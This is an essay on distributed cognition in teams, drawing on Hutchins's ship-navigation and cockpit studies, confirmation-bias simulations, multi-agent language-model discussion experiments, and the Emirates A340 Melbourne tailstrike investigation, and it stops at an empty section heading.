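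The rival explanation also fits the discovery of the missing term much better than Hutchins's does. One man deliberately looked for a fault, found it, and told the others what to change. He said that he was trying to work out what was wrong, and then that he knew. This makes it hard to accept the view of Bruno Latour, another contributor to the symposium, that thinking is a property of the whole team and that it therefore makes no sense for a sailor to say "I compute". The man did depend on the team's readings and on a card that others had filled in, but nobody else on the bridge seems to have made the connection.

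Local adjustment was also poorly suited to finding this fault. It tends to keep whatever makes each person's job easier, and leaving out deviation meant one less number to look up and add. A crew could divide up the sum C + V + RB efficiently and still get the wrong position. The crew found the fault only because the lines on the chart didn't meet and someone then asked why.

The most reasonable reading is therefore that local adjustment could plausibly have produced the division of labour, but finding the formula required someone to look for the error. One recording can show that a crew can reorganise itself under pressure without an announced plan, but not how often crews manage this or whether a written emergency procedure would have worked sooner. In this case it probably would have, since a card listing all four terms could have spared the crew 38 bad lines.

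Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, provide some evidence from manufacturing. They found that people solving problems with new equipment got different clues, ideas and resources in different settings. The plotter's discovery fits this well, since he found one clue on the chart and the other at the helm. But their finding is about where people learn, and it doesn't rule out someone then sitting down to design the solution.

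### What made recovery possible

The crew needed a backup, and they had a magnetic compass that did not depend on the gyrocompass and a deviation card prepared before the emergency. Some of them also knew the old method, although this helped less than it might have. Hutchins points out that all navigators know about deviation, so the plotter's discovery was partly a matter of remembering. Nobody used this knowledge for all 38 lines, even though it was in the sailors' heads and on the card.

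Modern crews also plan to fall back on manual methods. *Batten the Hatches* (2026), a study of cybersecurity among 16 military mariners, found that ten would bring in technical experts or more members of the navigation team. When an incident affected navigation equipment, the mariners relied on spare GPS receivers, isolated electronic systems and manual techniques. Several thought that dependence on electronic navigation had weakened traditional skills. Most would also slow down or head for open water or an anchorage, which gives a crew more time to recover but is harder in a narrow channel.

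Members of the crew also had to be able to change roles. After the failure, someone had to fetch the compass heading, look up the corrections and do the sums, which was nobody's ordinary job. The sailors were already used to helping with each other's work, and according to the University of St Andrews, having the work areas close together on the bridge made this easier. Being able to change roles makes a crew more robust than a spare instrument would, because the same people can cover many different failures, including ones that nobody has prepared for.

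However, changing roles uses up spare capacity. On the Palau, the plotter had to both draw the lines and work out why they were wrong.

The sailors could also hear each other. The plotter was talking mostly to himself when he said "add three to everything", but the bearing timer heard him and knew enough about the work to suggest an explanation. The explanation was wrong, but because the timer said it aloud, the plotter could correct it. A timer who received only the corrected bearings would have had no reason to ask about them.

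## Hutchins's simulated groups and the cost of too much communication

The sailors on the Palau recovered partly because they could hear each other, but Hutchins built a computer model in which a crew can go wrong by sharing as much as possible, as early as possible. He published it in *The Social Organization of Distributed Cognition* (1991) and returned to it in chapter 5 of *Cognition in the Wild*, where he describes it as a surprise that more communication is not always better.

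People on a ship's bridge often have to decide what they are looking at from incomplete or conflicting evidence, and they tend to give more weight to whatever fits what they already think. Hutchins used the model to study how the pattern of communication in a group affects this tendency, called *confirmation bias*.

### One simulated person

Each simulated person is a small *constraint network*. Its *nodes* stand for things the person might believe, and each node's level represents how strongly the person believes it. *Supporting links* join beliefs that fit together, so each raises the other's level, while *conflicting links* join beliefs that don't, so each lowers the other's. The computer updates the levels repeatedly until they stop changing, a process called *settling*. The network usually settles with one coherent set of beliefs active and competing sets inactive.

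For example, suppose someone glimpses an animal in poor light and has to decide whether it is a cat or a bird. The network has four nodes: fur, cat, feathers and bird. Fur and cat support each other, as do feathers and bird, and every other pair conflicts. The rule below simplifies one from Smart, in *Studying the Impact of Minority Views in a Computational Model*, a later simulation. In each cycle, every node receives

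net input = ½ × (level of the supporting node − levels of the two conflicting nodes).

A net input of 0.2 moves the node 20% of the way up to 1, and a net input of −0.2 moves it 20% of the way down to 0.

The animal looks mostly furry, so fur starts at 0.6 and feathers at 0.2. For a person with no expectations, the cat node receives ½ × (0.6 − 0.2 − 0) = 0.2 and starts to rise. A second person has the same evidence but expects a bird, so the bird node starts at 0.5. This person's cat node receives ½ × (0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5) = −0.05, so it stays at zero.

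| | Fur | Cat | Feathers | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expectation: start | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After one cycle | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| After two cycles | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Settled | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expecting a bird: start | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After one cycle | 0.39 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| After two cycles | 0.27 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Settled | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second person ends up certain that the animal is a bird, although the evidence for fur was three times as strong. They are also certain that it has feathers, despite having barely seen any.

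In *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), an online extract from the chapter, Hutchins names three things that determine which interpretation a lone network settles on. The first is the structure of its constraints, meaning which beliefs support or conflict with each other. The second is its access to evidence, which on a ship differs between the bearing taker and the plotter. The third is its starting beliefs, which are the only difference between the two people in the example. Group members who differ in any of these are likely to reach different interpretations, as long as they don't communicate too much.

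### What happens when they talk

In the model, a speaker's active nodes add to the activation of the same nodes in a listener. Hutchins could change who talks to whom, how strongly a speaker affects a listener (*persuasiveness*), and when the talking starts.

Suppose the person with no expectations has two colleagues who both expect a bird, and all three have the same evidence. They share only their opinions about what the animal is. In each cycle, a listener's cat and bird nodes receive an extra 0.4 times the level of the same node in each colleague. If they talk from the start, the first person's bird node receives

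½ × (0.2 − 0.6 − 0) + 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.2

and begins to rise. After five cycles it is at 0.68, while the cat node is at 0.31 and falling. All three settle on a bird.

If they instead work alone until they have settled, the first person is sure the animal is a cat by the time they talk. The bird node now receives −1 from the person's own beliefs and only +0.8 from the colleagues, so it stays off. The group remains split two to one. Waiting hasn't given the group the right answer, but the disagreement gives them a reason to look at the animal again, which the group that talked early doesn't have.

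Hutchins ran his simulated community repeatedly, increasing the networks' persuasiveness each time. The networks settled on an interpretation faster, some on one and some on the other, and then responded only a little to new evidence. He concluded that a group of completely connected minds would be more prone to confirmation bias than any of its members. He says only that "perhaps" real people sometimes communicate richly enough for this to happen. He cites a 1982 study by Buckhout in which groups who had witnessed a crime wrote joint descriptions of the suspect, which were more complete than individual descriptions but contained significantly more false details. The study shows that pooling descriptions can add errors, but not that the groups resisted correcting them.

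### Later simulations

Smart and Shadbolt (2012), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Team Sensemaking*, tested frequency and timing separately, using four simulated agents with beliefs about cats and birds. Every agent initially expected a bird, but the group's total evidence favoured a cat by 1.7 to 0.7. Without communication, two agents settled on the cat, one settled on the bird and one stayed undecided. Sharing beliefs every fourth cycle made little difference. When the agents shared beliefs every cycle, all four quickly settled on the bird.

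In longer runs of 30 cycles, the agents could communicate either only in cycles 1 to 5 or only in cycles 16 to 20. Early communication led them all to the bird, while late communication left them with roughly the beliefs they would have reached alone.

Smart and Shadbolt also compared agents that shared only the features they believed in with agents that shared only their opinions about the animal. They concluded that what the agents shared mattered little, since frequent sharing of either kind led them to choose the bird. But in their figures, one agent that would have chosen the cat on its own ended with its bird belief 0.42 above its cat belief when the agents shared features, and 1.14 above when they shared opinions. Sharing features probably didn't help more because the agents' beliefs about features weren't based only on evidence. As in the four-node example, an agent that expects a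 bird starts to believe in feathers and passes that belief on.

These results depend on all four agents having the same mistaken expectation, which works like the shared compass error on the Palau. They don't show that frequent communication would harm a group without one. In some cases it helps. Smart's simulation of minority views had 20 agents, five with evidence for a cat and 15 with evidence for a bird. When all the evidence was equally weak, connecting every agent to every other reduced the minority's influence. But when the minority's evidence was five times as strong, full connection was the only arrangement in which the group favored the cat over the bird.

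There is also some evidence from people. *Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, describes a 2005 experiment by Mason and colleagues in which participants guessed numbers from 0 to 100 to earn points and could see some of the others' guesses and scores. When the scores rose towards a single best number, groups did well if information spread quickly. When there were several good numbers but only one best, groups did better if most people saw only their neighbours' guesses and a few also saw guesses from people farther away. This gave some participants time to find the best number before everyone copied a merely good one.

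Confirmation bias can have the same benefit, since a slightly stubborn person may keep a useful alternative under consideration. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* uses other network models and finds that moderate bias often improves group learning, while stronger bias can harm it.

### Reaching a decision

A crew entering a harbour can't keep several interpretations open for long. In *Demographics of Conceptual Space* (2020), another extract from the chapter, Hutchins suggests that in some environments a group may do better to commit to one interpretation and sometimes be wrong than to be chronically undecided. Hierarchy and voting are two ways to force a decision.

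In a hierarchy, one network decides for everyone. If it receives nothing from the others, the group's decision is just one individual's decision, however many alternatives the others explored. According to *Communications’ Role in Hierarchy* (2020), this can happen even in groups that aren't meant to work this way. Hutchins mentions a ship collision in which someone's correct interpretation never reached the person in charge.

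In another version, the authority hears from everyone, but the others don't hear from each other. The authority then follows the overall weight of their reports and can change its mind when they change theirs. Amplification has much the same structure, which stops one copy's mistake from spreading directly to the others but doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

A majority vote can produce a different result from further discussion, although people often treat it as a shortcut to the same one. In the simulation of minority views, full communication led the group of 20 agents to the view of the five with strong evidence. If the agents had voted without communicating, the 15 with weak evidence would presumably have outvoted those five. Voting can reduce errors when people make them independently, but a simple count gives every vote equal weight, however good the voter's evidence is.

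Hutchins observes that groups that need both to explore and to agree often explore first and agree later. Members start by working in relative isolation. Each may be biased towards their own first idea, but the group as a whole is not, because members' ideas differ. They then exchange interpretations, which exposes each interpretation to evidence against it, and commit to one.

### Whether the model adds anything

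In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a mostly hostile review of *Cognition in the Wild*, Cosma Shalizi (1998) wrote that these models "really do nothing for the argument, still less the exposition", and suspected they were a hazing ritual of Hutchins's department. He also complained that Hutchins had no real theory of how people think together.

Shalizi is right that the simulations provide no evidence about the Palau. Nobody measured how persuasive its sailors were, and a person who hears a colleague's opinion can ask for reasons, which these networks can't do. The harm from early communication also follows fairly directly from letting opinions reinforce each other. But the model shows that a group can become more biased than its members without anyone reasoning worse than they would alone, which Hutchins's observations of successful crews could not have shown. Experiments would have to test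 whether real groups behave this way, and they are easier to run with language models than with ships' crews.

### Discussion among language models

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model discuss questions from a set of 2,400. They repeated this with three small open-weight models. Each copy first answered alone, then read the others' responses and answered again, for three rounds. In a control condition, each copy reconsidered its own answer the same number of times without seeing the others' answers.

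Discussion raised accuracy over a simple majority vote by about one percentage point in two of the models and by less in the third. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the control condition, depending on the model. In twelve-round discussions, the answers became so strongly correlated that the three copies were equivalent to roughly one independent voter.

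The copies often seemed to change their answers before reasoning about them. Batra and colleagues made them answer immediately after reading the others' responses, before they had written any reasoning. For one model, 65.4% of the changes that followed discussion were already present at this point, compared with 22.3% in the control condition. This looks like the direct influence in Hutchins's networks. However, the others' reasoning generally affected the copies more than the others' answers alone did, so the copies were doing more than counting opinions.

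Groups of different models also converge. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from seven companies to judge whether pieces of code were correct. On the 291 pieces for which every model gave a usable verdict throughout, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous decisions from 39.5% to 95.2% but changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, and after three rounds every wrong decision was unanimous.

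Most of this rise in unanimity was not due to discussion, however. When the models reconsidered without seeing each other's verdicts, unanimity rose almost 80% as much as it did with discussion. Showing them the verdicts without any reasoning produced about 92% of the full rise. An experiment that only compares agreement before and after a discussion can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of communication. Batra and colleagues' control condition avoids this problem, so their smaller effect is better evidence for Hutchins's idea.

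*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates the two causes in another way. In cases where a model kept its answer on a second look, it switched to another model's answer 29.3% of the time when shown that answer without any reasoning. Some of these switches corrected mistakes.

Seeing its own earlier answer can make a model much less likely to give in to a group. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted participants unanimously gave a wrong answer. One small model went along with them on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when the researchers hid it. A record of what each copy concluded alone, like a ship's bearing log, might therefore help some models resist the group.

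Shu also tested whether an outside check could correct the group. The check ran each piece of code on a fifth of its tests, and its result replaced one model's vote. Before discussion, this corrected the majority's decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions. After one round of discussion, it changed none, because too few decisions were close enough for one vote to change the outcome. Shu recommends running such checks before the models see each other's verdicts or reconsider their own.

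## How an airliner's cockpit remembers its landing speeds

Whereas a ship's navigation team works out a new position every few minutes, an airline crew works out its landing speeds once, while the aircraft is still high, and uses them later, when both pilots are much busier. Hutchins (1995), in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, follows these speeds through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a medium-sized jet, to find out what keeps them available in the meantime.

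His account is deliberately simplified. He took the procedures from a major airline's operations manual and interpreted them using his experience as a pilot and as an observer on more than 100 airline flights. He left out long examples from real flights because he thought the technical detail would overwhelm readers who don't fly. The paper therefore explains how the procedure works when a crew follows it, but it is weaker evidence about crews who are tired, hurried or interrupted.

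### Why a landing needs several speeds

Airliners have wings shaped for fast flight. If the aircraft slows too much, the wings can no longer hold it up. This is called a *stall*. It begins abruptly and always makes the aircraft lose height, so it is very dangerous near the ground. To fly slowly enough to land, the pilots extend *slats*, normally from the front edge of the wing, and *flaps*, normally from the back edge. These enlarge the wing and increase the lift it produces at a given speed.

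Each setting of the slats and flaps has a *minimum manoeuvring speed*, which leaves a safe margin above the stall. The crew must extend the next setting before the aircraft slows below that speed. Extending the slats and flaps while the aircraft is still flying fast puts heavy loads on them. Pilots following one operations manual therefore extend them close to the minimum speed, which leaves little room for error in remembering that speed.

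The landing speed is a compromise. Extra speed gives the pilots better control and a larger margin above the stall, but the brakes have to remove it before the runway ends. The aircraft should be almost ready to stop flying when its wheels touch down, but still have enough energy to climb away if the pilots have to abandon the landing.

All these speeds depend on weight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so for a given wing setting

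new speed = old speed × √(new weight ÷ old weight).

An MD-80 should land at 128 knots when it weighs 122,000 pounds and at about 133 knots when it weighs 132,000. Because its weight varies with passengers, cargo and fuel, pilots can't rely on one memorized set of speeds and need to look them up for every landing.

### From one weight to four markers

One pilot flies the aircraft. The other, the *monitoring pilot*, talks to air traffic control, operates the aircraft's systems and reads the checklists. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the monitoring pilot looks at the fuel panel, which also displays the *gross weight*, the weight of the aircraft and everything in it. In Hutchins's example, the gross weight is 121,600 pounds.

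The cockpit has a booklet with a page for every 2,000 pounds of weight, and the monitoring pilot opens it to the page for 122,000 pounds. By the formula above, a difference of 2,000 pounds changes the landing speed by only about one knot, so the rounding does little harm. Each page lists speeds already worked out for its weight, so the pilot can look them up instead of calculating them.

The monitoring pilot puts the open booklet where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot has an airspeed dial with *speed bugs*, small markers that slide around its edge. The flying pilot repeats the numbers and sets one dial, and the monitoring pilot sets the other. The card lists eight speeds, of which the crew marks four:

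| Marker | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 227 knots | Minimum manoeuvring speed with slats and flaps in |
| 177 knots | Minimum manoeuvring speed with only the slats out |
| 152 knots | Minimum manoeuvring speed with slats out and flaps at 15° |
| 128 knots | Landing speed with slats out and flaps at 40° |

Ten to fifteen minutes later the aircraft starts to slow, and the needle moves anticlockwise towards the first marker. As it nears 227, the flying pilot calls for the slats. The monitoring pilot moves a handle to the matching label, and the slats extend. The crew needs some flap as the needle nears 177 and more before it passes 152. At about 1,000 feet above the airport, they select the final setting and hold the approach speed.

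Each step the crew has taken by this point is easy, as on the ship. They
 used the plane's weight to find the right page of speeds, read the speeds aloud, marked them on two dials, and used the marks to decide when to call for particular wing settings.

### How long each record lasts

The booklet is the most durable of these records. It is valid for the life of the aircraft, and nothing the crew does in flight changes the printed numbers. A pilot could mislay it, but the operating manual contains the same speeds. The choice of page is less permanent, since anyone can turn to another. While the booklet stays open at the chosen page, it preserves both the speeds and the weight the crew used to choose them.

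Spoken numbers are as short-lived in a cockpit as on a ship's bridge, but pilots can listen to them while using their eyes for something else. Hutchins points out that flying often overloads a pilot's vision while making little use of hearing.

The pilots' own memories are harder to assess. A pilot who sets each speed right after reading it has to remember it for only a few seconds, but one who reads several before setting any has to keep repeating them mentally, and a radio call can easily interfere. Hutchins thinks the most common mistake at this stage is probably swapping two digits. Saying, hearing and setting the speeds may also leave a longer-lasting memory of them, but he had no evidence of how good it was or how long it lasted.

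A marker stays where the pilot put it, however many radio calls follow, so the crew can prepare the speeds during a quiet part of the descent and use them during a busy one. They can't do it much earlier, because they need to be close enough to the airport to predict their landing weight accurately. The speeds in the booklet were calculated long before the flight, in an office, by someone who didn't have to fly an aircraft at the same time.

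A marker also preserves mistakes. If a pilot sets 138 knots instead of 128, the marker will still be at 138 half an hour later. A correct setting can also become out of date. Suppose air traffic control makes the aircraft circle until it has burned another 6,000 pounds of fuel. The right landing speed falls by about three knots, but the marker stays at the old speed until someone moves it. The old speed is now slightly too high, so this error doesn't bring the aircraft closer to a stall.

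### Seeing instead of remembering

Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to describe speed bugs as memory aids, as people usually do. Without a speed bug, a pilot on final approach has to remember that the target is 128 knots, read 132 from the dial and subtract one from the other. With one, the pilot looks at whether the needle is next to the marker. The marker, like a written note, doesn't improve the pilot's memory. Hutchins says the cockpit remembers the speed in the sense that the cockpit as a whole keeps it available, whether or not it literally has a memory.

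The pilot still has to remember which wing setting goes with each marker, because the markers have no labels. Hutchins describes experienced pilots as seeing the dial in regions: between 227 and 177 the slats should be out, between 177 and 152 there should be some flap, and below 128 there is danger. These meanings aren't printed on the dial, but they stay the same from flight to flight while the numbers change, so pilots can learn them thoroughly.

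Hutchins supports his claim by analysing the task, and he didn't test pilots' memories. Researchers could cover the markers and the card during an approach and ask the pilots for the four speeds. If most pilots knew them, the markers would look more like a backup for memory than a replacement. Even then, his description of what pilots do when they look at the dial could be correct, since a person can know a number without using it.

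The dial also has a fifth marker, which pilots call the "salmon bug" because of its orange colour. It shows the speed the crew has selected for the automatic systems, and on final approach both pilots use it as their target. The monitoring pilot has to speak up whenever the speed is more than five knots from the target. The base of the salmon bug covers about ten knots of the scale, so the pilot can check this without subtracting. If the needle points at any part of the base, the speed is within five knots of the target.

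The marker's designers did not intend this use, which pilots discovered themselves. The engineer who wrote the airspeed dial's specifications for the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that they gave the width of the marker's tip but not of its base. In the drawings, the base just fits between two of the large lines on the scale, which are ten knots apart. The engineers wanted a marker that was easy to find and never hid more than one of those lines.

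Designers can easily remove a useful feature by accident if nobody planned it. Many newer cockpits replaced the dial with a *speed tape*, a vertical strip of numbers on a screen. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, a later report for NASA, Hutchins argues that this took away more than the designers realised. A round dial looks different at high and low speeds, even from the corner of the eye, and it always shows the aircraft's full range of flying speeds. A tape looks much the same at any speed and usually shows only part of the range. Many pilots told researchers that they were uncomfortable with tapes but struggled to explain why.

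Hutchins mentions at least one fatal accident that people have linked to a crew losing track of its speed while using a tape. One accident can't show that tapes are more dangerous overall, especially since newer cockpits differ from older ones in many other ways. But Hutchins argues convincingly for the more modest claim that a designer who thinks an airspeed display only has to show the current speed accurately will not know what else to preserve.

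### The checks and the weight they share

In the NASA report, Hutchins explains that detecting an error requires comparing at least two representations of the same thing. The MD-80 procedure creates many such representations, so it gives the pilots many comparisons to make:

| What the pilots can compare | What they can discover |
|---|---|
| The spoken speeds and the flying pilot's repetition | A misheard number |
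| The markers on a dial and the card | A marker in the wrong place |
| The markers on the two dials | A marker that only one pilot set wrongly |
| The call for a wing setting and the needle | A call at the wrong speed |
| The slat indicator and the setting requested | Slats that have not extended |
| The needle and the salmon bug | An aircraft flying too fast or too slowly |
| The weight on the card and the weight on the fuel panel | The wrong card |

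The airline requires some of these comparisons. During the final approach checklist, the monitoring pilot reads out "Flight instruments and bugs", and each pilot has to compare the markers on their own dial with those on the other dial and with the card. The correct reply is "Set and cross-checked", although Hutchins notes that stating the actual speeds is a more complete check. At 500 feet the monitoring pilot must also call out the aircraft's speed relative to its target, such as "plus four" for four knots above.

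The way the crew divides the work allows other comparisons. The flying pilot calls for the flaps and the monitoring pilot moves the handle. Hutchins thinks the work was originally divided this way so that the flying pilot could keep both hands on the controls, since the nose tends to rise or fall as the flaps extend. This division also means a second person hears each request and can check the speed before carrying it out.

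Most of this protection depends on using the right weight. Suppose the monitoring pilot opens the booklet at 112,000 pounds instead of 122,000. By the earlier formula, the landing speed on that card would be about 123 knots instead of 128. The monitoring pilot reads out 123, the flying pilot repeats it correctly, and both set their markers to it. The dials match each other and the card, so both pilots can truthfully reply "Set and cross-checked".

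The speeds agree because they share an error, like bearings taken with a faulty gyrocompass. Landing speeds have traditionally been about 1.3 times the stall speed, so this aircraft would stall at about 98 knots. Using the wrong card reduces the margin above the stall speed from 30 knots to 25. If the aircraft then flies five knots below the marker, the margin falls to 20, and the monitoring pilot doesn't have to say anything about a deviation that small.

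A pilot can discover the mistake by comparing the 112,000 on the card with the 121,600 on the fuel panel. This takes only a moment, because the card normally sits a few inches below the panel. A pilot might also feel that the speeds are too low for such a heavy aircraft, but a five-knot difference could easily seem normal. The comparison with the panel is therefore the most valuable one in the table, yet Hutchins describes it as something pilots may do during another check, not as a required step. He thinks it depends on how much time they have and whether they feel that things are going well, as a crew with the wrong card and matching dials probably would.

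Even this comparison protects only the choice of card. The weight on the panel is normally the sum of the fuel on board and the weight of the loaded aircraft without fuel, which someone worked out before departure. If that figure is wrong, the panel and the card can agree on a wrong weight. (A wrong weight has caused at least one fatal accident.)

Counting comparisons can therefore make a procedure look safer than it is. In the NASA report, Hutchins praises an airline that changed how its crews set a new altitude. One pilot enters the altitude, announces it and keeps pointing at the display until the other reads it aloud. By his count, this gives the pilots eight opportunities to detect an error instead of four. But he doesn't say how many errors it prevented, and eight opportunities aren't necessarily twice as good as four. If both pilots misheard the controller in the same way, one could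 point at the wrong altitude and the other could read it aloud without either noticing the error.

### How often crews make the checks

Hutchins writes that he never saw a crew fail to work out and set its approach speeds. Even if he watched for this on 100 independent flights, a true failure rate of 3% would have given him about a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures. An airline would consider 3% disastrous. His remark concerns only crews that forget the speeds altogether. The paper gives no rate for crews that set the wrong speeds, or for checks that miss a mistake.

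*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) provides the kind of count that Hutchins lacked, though it covers cockpit work in general. Berman sat behind the pilots on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and tried to record every departure from procedure, however small. He recorded 899, about 15 per flight, and the crews caught or discussed only 18% of them.

These departures from procedure don't mean that the crews were careless. One of the airlines had ten checklists with a total of 197 items, and pilots can depart from procedure in several ways on each item. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews probably did so in well under 1% of the opportunities. Some departures were sensible, as when a busy pilot talked to air traffic control before making a routine call. In the 31 flights the researchers examined for consequences, 89% of the departures had no visible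 effect beyond slightly weakening the safeguards.

The crews caught 32 of 62 cases in which someone had set up the aircraft's systems wrongly, but only one of 113 cases in which a pilot had skipped a verification. Dismukes and Berman suggest that the difference may reflect how noticeable the consequences are. A switch in the wrong position stays visible, whereas a skipped check leaves nothing to see. The same probably applies to the landing speeds. A misplaced marker is visible for the rest of the approach, but nothing in the cockpit shows whether either pilot compared the card with the fuel panel.

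Pilots can also give the expected reply without making the check. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, a shorter account of the same study, Berman and Dismukes (2010) report 43 replies given without effective visual verification. One captain answered "Closed" to a question about the doors while looking down into a flight bag. The aft cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Another captain looked straight at a switch that was off and said it was on, perhaps because the captain expected to see it on.

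A pilot could say "Set and cross-checked" in either of these ways. The reply would sound the same as if the pilot had compared every marker, so the other pilot would trust the speeds more without any better reason to. Stating the actual speeds helps a little, because the pilot has to get the numbers from somewhere, although they could come from memory. Berman and Dismukes recommend pointing at each item while answering, a habit they saw one pilot use. This slows the pilot down slightly and directs both pilots' attention to the item.

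### Acting on an unfinished request

The checks on landing speeds use numbers that both pilots can see or hear. Each pilot also has to know what the other is trying to do, which no instrument displays. *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (Hutchins and Klausen, 1996), listed as a companion study on Hutchins's project page *Distributed Cognition in Aviation*, deals with this. Unlike the speeds paper, it analyses a flight simulator recording of what a particular crew said and did.

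The exchange concerns permission to climb. One pilot began a request, and the other acted on it before it was complete. Hutchins and Klausen attribute this to the pilots' shared expectations. In a similar, invented example, an aircraft is about to reach the highest altitude that air traffic control has allowed, and the captain says, "See if we can..." The first officer picks up the microphone and asks for a higher altitude. The captain's words could have meant many things, but both pilots know that the flight plan calls for a higher altitude, that they need permission to climb, and that the first officer is handling the radio.

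The captain can leave the sentence unfinished only if the captain expects the first officer to know these things too. In the NASA report, Hutchins shows that such expectations can also make silence informative. If a controller gives an instruction and the pilot who handles the radio doesn't answer, the other pilot notices at once, though someone without their training wouldn't, because both pilots know that there should have been an answer.

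Shared expectations save time, but they can also lead a pilot to act on a request that the other pilot never meant to make. For example, the captain may want a more direct route, but the first officer assumes the captain wants a higher altitude and asks the controller for one. This mistake is fairly easy to correct because the captain can hear the request and interrupt. It would be harder to correct if the first officer had silently typed the request into a computer on the far side of the cockpit. In the NASA report, Hutchins cites captains who complained that they had difficulty supervising first officers' use of the flight management computer because each pilot's keypad and screen were hard to see from the other seat.

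One exchange shows that pilots can coordinate this way, but not how often they guess correctly. Dismukes and Berman recorded 56 cases of poor coordination between pilots on the 60 flights they observed, and found that crews departed from procedure substantially more on their first flight or first day together. These pilots had the same training and knew the same procedures. If the extra departures came from unfamiliarity with each other, standard training gives two strangers many of the expectations they need to fly together, and they learn the rest by working with each other.

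## When cross-checks fail in a cockpit and on a bridge

On the night of 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people on board ran off the end of a runway in Melbourne before it could climb. Its tail scraped the runway, and it then hit a light and several antennas. The pilots circled over the bay to jettison fuel and landed safely. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the crew had planned the take-off with a weight 100 tonnes too low. The airline's procedures included five checks that should have caught the error.

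### One wrong digit

The aircraft's flight computer had the right weight, 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add one tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9 into a laptop that calculates settings for the take-off. He entered 262.9, most likely because he pressed the 2 key instead of the 3 next to it. Investigators later entered both weights into one of the aircraft's laptops:

| | 262.9 tonnes | 362.9 tonnes |
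|---|---|---|
| Speed at which to raise the nose | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| Temperature setting for the engines | 74°C | 43°C |
| Green dot speed | 225 knots | 265 knots |

Airliners often take off with less than full power to reduce engine wear. On this aircraft, the crew does this by setting a temperature higher than the real one, and the higher the setting, the lower the power. *Green dot speed* is the aircraft's most efficient speed with its flaps and wheels retracted. It depends only on weight and altitude, so it is a good test of whether the weight is right.

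The first officer thought 74°C looked high. He meant to check it, but other tasks distracted him, and he believed later checks would catch any mistake.

### The five checks

The first officer copied the weight and the results onto his flight plan and handed the laptop to the captain, who had to check the entries against the flight computer. The captain read the runway details aloud, then continued silently for about half a minute. During that time, someone else in the cockpit made an unrelated comment, and both pilots answered. The captain remembered being distracted, and the investigators could not establish whether he finished the check.

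Next, the airline required the two pilots to compare aloud the weights in the flight computer and the laptop. The similar comparison on the MD-80, between the speed card and the fuel panel, was optional. The two pilots skipped the required comparison, and the captain typed the laptop's results into the flight computer while the first officer read their departure clearance back to air traffic control.

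Next, the captain read the results from the flight computer while the first officer compared them with the flight plan. They matched because both had come from the laptop. The ATSB doesn't count this comparison among the five checks, since it was meant to catch copying errors.

The third of the five checks was a silent comparison of the weight on the flight plan with the weight in the flight computer. The voice recorder could not show whether either pilot made it. Pilots could also read the instructions as requiring the comparison only if the weight had changed, which it hadn't.

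After that, the first officer had to read both weights aloud. He correctly read 361.9 from the flight computer. The weight on the flight plan was 262.9, but he read out 326.9 and immediately corrected himself to 362.9. He assumed he had miscopied the weight from the laptop, so he changed the first 2 on the flight plan to a 3. The captain heard two weights that agreed, and the procedure did not require him to look at the one written on the flight plan.

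The last check compared the laptop's green dot speed with the one that the flight computer had worked out from the correct weight. The two had to agree within 2 knots. The square-root formula for landing speeds also applies here:

225 × √(362.9 ÷ 262.9) ≈ 264 knots.

The 40-knot difference is therefore almost exactly what a 100-tonne error should produce. The check was sensitive enough to reveal an error of about 8 tonnes.

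The captain had read out a speed of 225 about a minute earlier. When the first officer read out 265, the captain hesitated and said "yes" instead of the standard "checked". The ATSB suggests that he expected any difference to be in the last digit, which was 5 in both numbers. He may have been treating the speeds as strings of digits, as the bearing takers on Navy ships often did with directions.

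### Which checks were independent

The comparison between the flight computer's settings and the flight plan failed because both sets of figures depended on the same wrong weight. Comparing them more carefully would not have caught this common-source error.

Each of the five official checks, by contrast, compared the weight from the laptop, or a speed based on it, with information from another source. Any of them could have exposed the error if the crew had carried it out as intended.

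But a check can lose its independence while people are making it. The captain heard both weights from the first officer, who read them out already knowing what the weight should be. This expectation seems to have influenced what he read, a risk that Seifert and Hutchins had seen for bearing takers. His correction also removed the best remaining evidence of the error. His flight plan now showed the right weight beside speeds for the wrong one, so anyone who checked only the weight would have found nothing wrong.

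The green dot check had a similar weakness. The airline allowed captains to take the comparison speed from either the laptop or a handbook. A captain who looked up the correct weight in the handbook would have found the same speed as the flight computer's. Both speeds would have been correct, so the check would have missed the laptop's error.

The checks also shared causes of failure, because the same two pilots did them all in about three minutes in a busy cockpit. If five checks were independent and each missed one error in ten, all five would miss only one in 100,000. The ATSB points out that several comparisons of the same weight so close together may have seemed redundant. The first officer was already relying on later checks when he ignored his doubt about the temperature. Adding another check can therefore make people less careful with the ones they already have.

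Conversation contributes to these failures. Johnson, in *The Team-Based Operation of Safety-Critical Programmable Systems*, cites a NASA study of 107 incidents in which crews neglected one task while attending to another. In 68 of them, crews reported being distracted by communication, most often a discussion between the pilots.

Extra people did not help in Melbourne either. Two relief pilots were on the flight, and the relief captain usually checked the take-off calculation himself, sometimes on a second laptop. This time the first officer was using one laptop and people in the cockpit were blocking access to the other.

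### Why the figures looked normal

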